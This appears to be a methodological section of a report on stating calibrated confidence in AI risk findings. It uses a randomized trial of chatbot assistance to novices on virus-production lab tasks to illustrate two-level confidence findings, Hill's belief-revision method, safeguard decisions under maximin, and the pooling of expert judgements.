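*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked on their own in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus, and participants had safety training but no technical help. Of the 153, 77 were randomly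 assigned chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 had the internet alone. The chatbots ran without safety classifiers, filters that block dangerous requests.

The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the chatbot users (5.2%) and five of the others (6.6%) did. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. On these figures alone, chatbots could have cut the completion rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

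Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model, an analysis they had not planned before the trial. They estimated an uplift of 1.42 on a typical task, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62, where uplift is the success rate with chatbots divided by the rate without them.

Both intervals happen to end at 2.62, but only the one for a typical task converts directly into a likelihood. It is Bayesian, so a reader can say that, given the data and the model, the uplift has about a 2.5% chance of exceeding 2.62. The interval for the core sequence is a classical confidence interval based on nine completions, which doesn't give the probability that the uplift exceeds a value.

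Other results slightly favoured the chatbots. Among chatbot users, 68.8% grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the others, and a larger share reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

### Drafting findings at two confidence levels

"An uplift of 1.4" could describe one task or the whole sequence. A reader who applied 1.42 to each of three independent tasks would expect an uplift of about 2.9 for the sequence, but the same Bayesian model's estimate is 1.32. The team should therefore write out the event in full. For example, the event could be that the chatbots available in summer 2025, without safety classifiers, made a novice working alone for eight weeks in an equipped laboratory more than 2.6 times as likely to complete a typical task as the internet alone did. The threshold of 2.6 suits the trial's results,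 but ideally policymakers would supply the threshold that matters for their decision.

The model's 2.5% is too exact to publish as the probability of that event, because it comes from a single site and from an analysis that the researchers chose after seeing how few people finished. Calling the event "very unlikely", which the IPCC defines as a probability of 0–10%, leaves some room for these doubts.

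On the IPCC's grid, the evidence looks medium, because this is one large and careful trial, and earlier hands-on studies were short or had ten or fewer participants. Agreement is medium at best, because language models outscore experts on written biology tests, which suggests they could help more than they seem to have helped the participants. A team could reasonably attach medium confidence to the 10% ceiling.

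To reach high confidence, the team can widen its claim by raising the ceiling, to at most a 30% probability of an uplift above 2.6, or by moving the threshold, to at most a 10% probability of an uplift above 5. If a decision depends on whether the uplift exceeds 2.6, the team should raise the ceiling, because the other version doesn't limit the probability of an uplift between 2.6 and 5.

The following findings illustrate the format. A real team might well choose other numbers.

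| Uplift on a typical task | Medium confidence | High confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 (chatbots help at all) | At least 66% | At least 50% |
| Above 2.6 | At most 10% | At most 30% |

The Bayesian model gives an 85.5% probability that the uplift is above 1, so the upper row also leaves a margin. The four findings are consistent, because a distribution with 20% below 1, 75% between 1 and 2.6, and 5% above 2.6 satisfies them all. If another chapter relied on an expert survey and called an uplift above 3 "likely", the check would expose a contradiction, because the probability of an uplift above 3 can't be at least 66% when the probability of one above 2.6 is at most 30%.

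The record of evidence could be short:

- *In favour of the ceiling:* Chance decided who got a chatbot, and the people who assessed the samples didn't know which group they came from. The participants had some of the strongest models of the time, without filters.
- *Against it:* Only nine people completed the core sequence. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing it, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Participants had only four hours of training with chatbots, and 40% of the chatbot users never uploaded an image.
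- *Outside its scope:* Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate.
- *Independence:* The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, paid for part of the trial, and staff from AI companies helped with its design and operation. The funders had no authority over the design.

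### Two safeguard decisions

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to add a safety classifier to a chatbot from summer 2025. The classifier would also block some legitimate research questions, which costs 15 units of utility in a pilot with 200 users. Without it, the developer expects a loss of 100 if the uplift is above 2.6 and no loss otherwise. A release to 200,000 similar users multiplies both figures by 1,000. The developer accepts medium confidence for possible losses up to 1,000 and requires high confidence beyond that. With these invented numbers, the two decisions differ:

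| | Pilot | Public release |
|---|---|---|
| Possible loss without the classifier | 100 | 100,000 |
| Confidence required | Medium | High |
| Ceiling on the probability of an uplift above 2.6 | 10% | 30% |
| Highest expected loss without the classifier | 10 | 30,000 |
| Cost of the classifier | 15 | 15,000 |
| Choice under maximin | No classifier | Classifier |

A developer who used the model's 2.5% for both decisions would leave the classifier out both times. If the team had published only its medium-confidence findings, the developer would have no upper limit on the probability of a large uplift from the public release. The developer would still add the classifier, but would also take any other precaution that cost less than 100,000, however unlikely a large uplift was.

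### Revising nested sets after a surprise

An author team also needs a way to revise its sets when new results come in. Hill (2022), in *Updating confidence in beliefs*, bases his method on the maxim that people should keep the beliefs they hold with more confidence and give up the ones they hold with less. In the simplest version, each confidence level has a threshold, and thresholds are lower at higher levels. The revision then has four steps:

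1. For every distribution in a level's set, find the probability that it gave to the new observation.
2. Discard the distributions that gave it less than the level's threshold.
3. Update the remaining distributions on the observation in the usual Bayesian way.
4. If no distribution remains at a level, use the revised set from the next level up.

In symbols, a set *C* becomes

$$C_E=\{\,p(\cdot\mid E) : p\in C,\ p(E)\ge\rho(C)\,\}$$

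where *E* is the observation and ρ(*C*) is the threshold for that set.

The method is useful for AI because people start out knowing almost nothing about many AI questions. In Hill's example, a new drug cures 75 of its first 100 patients. An investor who knew nothing beforehand could not rule out any cure rate from 0 to 100%. If she updates a single set of probabilities by one standard rule, she still cannot rule out any rate after the trial. If she uses another, she settles on exactly 75%. Hill's method gives the first result at the highest confidence level and the second at the lowest, and the range narrows as the confidence level falls. The investor might have high confidence that the cure rate is at least 25%, and more limited confidence that it is at least 60%.

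The biology trial provides a surprise to test the method on. Before it, experts and superforecasters predicted that 27% of the chatbot users would complete the core sequence, and 12% of the others. If 27% had been right, the chance of exactly four completions among 77 people would have been less than one in a million. Suppose a panel had built its sets around that forecast and used thresholds of 5%, 1% and 0.1%. Each completion rate in the table stands for a distribution that gives every chatbot user that chance, independently of the others:

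| Confidence | Rates in the set before the trial | Threshold | Rates that pass the threshold | Set after the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 20–35% | 5% | 2–10.5% | 5–14%, from the high level |
| High | 5–60% | 1% | 1–14% | 5–14% |
| Very high | 0–100% | 0.1% | 0.6–17.5% | 0.6–17.5% |

No rate from 20% to 35% passes the medium threshold, so the panel drops its medium-confidence forecast and returns to what it believed with high confidence, narrowed by the result. A Bayesian who had been certain the rate was 27% would still believe it, but one who had started with a uniform prior over all rates would have moved to about 6%. Changing its forecast therefore sets the panel apart from overconfident Bayesians, but not from all Bayesians.

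The surprise was more about how hard the tasks were than how much chatbots helped. The forecasters expected an uplift of 27/12, or 2.25, which lies inside the interval of 0.24 to 2.62 for the core sequence. A panel could therefore abandon its forecast of the completion rate and still keep much of its opinion about uplift, which is another reason to define the event carefully.

New evidence can also overturn an assumption. In another of Hill's examples, someone assumes that patients' results are independent, then sees successes and failures alternate perfectly through 10,000 trials. If she keeps her assumption, she still gives the next patient a 50% chance, although the pattern suggests a success. Under Hill's method, she drops the assumption if she held it with limited confidence. An AI panel might assume that high scores on biology tests translate into help with lab work, and it should decide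 in advance how confident it is in that assumption.

Someone has to choose the thresholds, which Hill compares to significance levels in statistics. A person with higher thresholds draws bolder conclusions from the same data. Hill treats the caution in learning that thresholds reflect as separate from the caution in deciding, which his cautiousness coefficient expresses. In an assessment, however, scientists would set the thresholds, so their caution would partly shape sets that are supposed to represent only beliefs. The team should at least publish the thresholds it used.

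### When the question is about newer models

The trial's models were more than a year old by October 2026. Participants gained access to two new models during the trial, one of them only four days before it ended. Newer models may help novices more, because users become more skilled and the tools improve. The chatbots in the trial often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and Hong and colleagues note that specialised biology models have since reduced such errors.

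The draft finding that chatbots probably provide some help should therefore still hold as models get better, provided that nobody filters their answers. The upper bound on a large uplift is much less likely to hold.

Hill's method doesn't itself detect outdated evidence. Suppose a new trial gives a newer model to 77 novices, and 20 of them (26%) complete the core sequence. An analyst who treats this as more evidence on the old question starts from the sets in the last table. No rate at medium or high confidence passes its threshold, and at very high confidence only rates between 13% and 17.5% remain. That range excludes the 26% observed in the new trial because the analyst has applied, with very high confidence, a limit for the old models to the new one.

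If the analyst treats the newer model as a separate question and starts from a range of 0–100%, the same 1% threshold gives 16–38% at high confidence. She could also use the older trial at a lower confidence level, as a judgement she is willing to abandon.

Readers can apply the finding to current models only until its expiry date. With a limit of one year from the end of the trial, the finding would have expired in August 2026, only six months after Hong and colleagues published their results. A trigger may work better than a date, for instance the release of a model that reliably answers the DNA questions that the 2025 chatbots got wrong.

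An expired finding still contains some information, so deleting it would be wasteful. One possible convention is to move it down a confidence level:

| Confidence | Ceiling on an uplift above 2.6 before expiry | Ceiling after expiry |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 10% |
| Medium | 10% | 30% |
| High | 30% | None |

The developer who runs the same pilot with a newer chatbot would then have a highest expected loss of 30 and would add the classifier there too. One level is arbitrary, so authors who can reassess the evidence should do that instead. The convention is for readers who have to decide before anyone has reassessed it.

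### Combining confidence triplets

A team could instead record each expert's judgement as what Lohn calls a "confidence triplet", the three shares for certainty, contrary certainty and ignorance from the previous section. Lohn combines two experts by multiplying each part of one triplet by each part of the other. In one of his examples, an analyst considers both experts only 30% reliable, so 70% of each triplet is ignorance:

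| | B: catastrophe, 6% | B: no catastrophe, 24% | B: ignorance, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: catastrophe, 4.5%** | 0.27% for | 1.08% conflict | 3.15% for |
| **A: no catastrophe, 25.5%** | 1.53% conflict | 6.12% against | 17.85% against |
| **A: ignorance, 70%** | 4.20% for | 16.80% against | 49.00% ignorance |

The cells for catastrophe add up to 7.6%, and the cells where the experts contradict each other add up to 2.6%. Under Yager's rule, the analyst adds the 2.6% to ignorance, while under Dempster's rule she leaves it out and scales the rest up to 100%. The choice hardly matters here, because the range from Belief to Plausibility is 7.6–59% under Yager's rule and 7.8–58% under Dempster's.

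Both rules treat the experts as independent sources, so they give a Belief higher than either expert's own. Two authors who have read the same trial are not independent. For experts who share evidence, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which is closer to an average and gives a range of 5.2–75%.

Hill's rule could use any of these ranges as a single set. If a safeguard is worth its cost only above a certain probability of catastrophe, the choice of pooling method then matters under maximin when that threshold is between 58% and 75%. None of the three methods produces the wider range that the rule requires when the stakes are higher.

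The triplets seem more useful as part of the record of evidence. Before a team discusses a finding, each author could write down how strong the evidence is for an uplift above 2.6 and how strong it is against. If one author sees strong evidence against and another sees hardly any evidence either way, they disagree about how much the trial establishes. The team could then choose a confidence level in words, as IPCC authors do.

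### Obstacles

**Defining the harm.** The trial concerns only one of the steps that lead to harm: someone has to want to cause it, obtain materials, complete the work and use the result. The loss of 100 in the developer's example does not show these steps. Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on what counts as a meaningful uplift for novices.

A team can grade the links separately, as long as it states the probability of each one given that the previous ones have happened. For example, if it has high confidence that the probability of a group making an attempt is at most 20%, and that the probability of success if a group tries is at most 30%, it can have high confidence that the probability of a successful attempt is at most 6%. It does not need to assume that the two are independent. If it has only medium confidence in one link, it has medium confidence in the product too.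 This method works only if the team can put an upper limit on the probability of each link, which may be impossible when a link depends on the intentions of hostile groups.

**AI risk assessments have few independent lines of evidence.** For climate sensitivity, the IPCC can compare evidence from the industrial era with evidence from the distant past. For novice uplift, a team has one large trial, several small or short studies, and written tests that measure something else. Many AI risks don't have even that, because they concern systems that nobody has built. For those risks, a team that followed the IPCC's guidance might be able to report only its ratings of evidence and agreement.

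**Expert camps far apart.** The sceptics and the concerned experts in the study that Lohn cites gave probabilities of 0.1% and 25% for an existential catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that the groups also supplied ranges at two levels:

| | Medium confidence | High confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0–1% | 0–20% |
| Concerned experts | 10–40% | 2–90% |

The two groups' medium-confidence ranges don't overlap. Under Hill's method for combining groups, the panel's high-confidence range is 2–20% if it gives each consensus the higher of the two groups' confidence levels, and 0–90% if it gives it the lower. With an upper limit of 90%, maximin favours almost any precaution with a guaranteed cost below the loss it prevents. The panel would do better to publish the two groups' ranges side by side, because a combined range of 0–90% suggests that neither group holds a firmer view.

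This obstacle is most serious for catastrophic risks and much less serious for narrower questions. Experts whose estimates of extinction risk differ 250-fold might agree much more closely on whether a chatbot doubles a student's chance of successfully growing cells.

**Burden on authors.** Applying the six steps to one trial took several paragraphs. A team would have to repeat them for every finding and again after each expiry date, and the United Nations panel had about a month and a half for its preliminary report. The team can avoid most of this work by drafting two-level findings only for questions relevant to a known decision, and by using shared templates for the definitions and the record. An assessment with annual reports could still publish a finding after its evidence had expired, so findings that expire this quickly would fit better in the panel's thematic briefs.

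### Partial adoption

An assessment body could adopt parts of the procedure and still improve on what governments receive now:

| What authors add | What a decision maker can do with it |
|---|---|
| A defined event with a date | Check later whether the finding was right |
| A numerical range beside "likely" | Use the finding as a floor or a ceiling in a calculation |
| Ratings of evidence and agreement | Rely less on weakly supported claims, even if they have no probability |
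| One ceiling with high confidence | Settle any decision that would come out the same at every probability below it |
| An expiry date or trigger | Know when to ask for a new assessment |

The first three additions need no new theory, since the IPCC already makes them. They wouldn't be enough for Hill's rule, because ratings of evidence don't determine a set of probabilities on their own. If a body also attached a confidence level to each range, the rule would have at least one set of probabilities to use.

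Assessments could then add two-level findings for a few questions at a time. The public release decision, like the planner's climate policy, could need only one answer from the authors. The developer needs to know whether they have high confidence that the probability of an uplift above 2.6 is below 15%, the probability at which the classifier becomes worth its cost.

Developers could do the same in their own statements. If the company in the previous section had evidence to support high confidence that the probability is below 6%, and reported this alongside "cannot rule out", the regulator could allow the release with safeguards.
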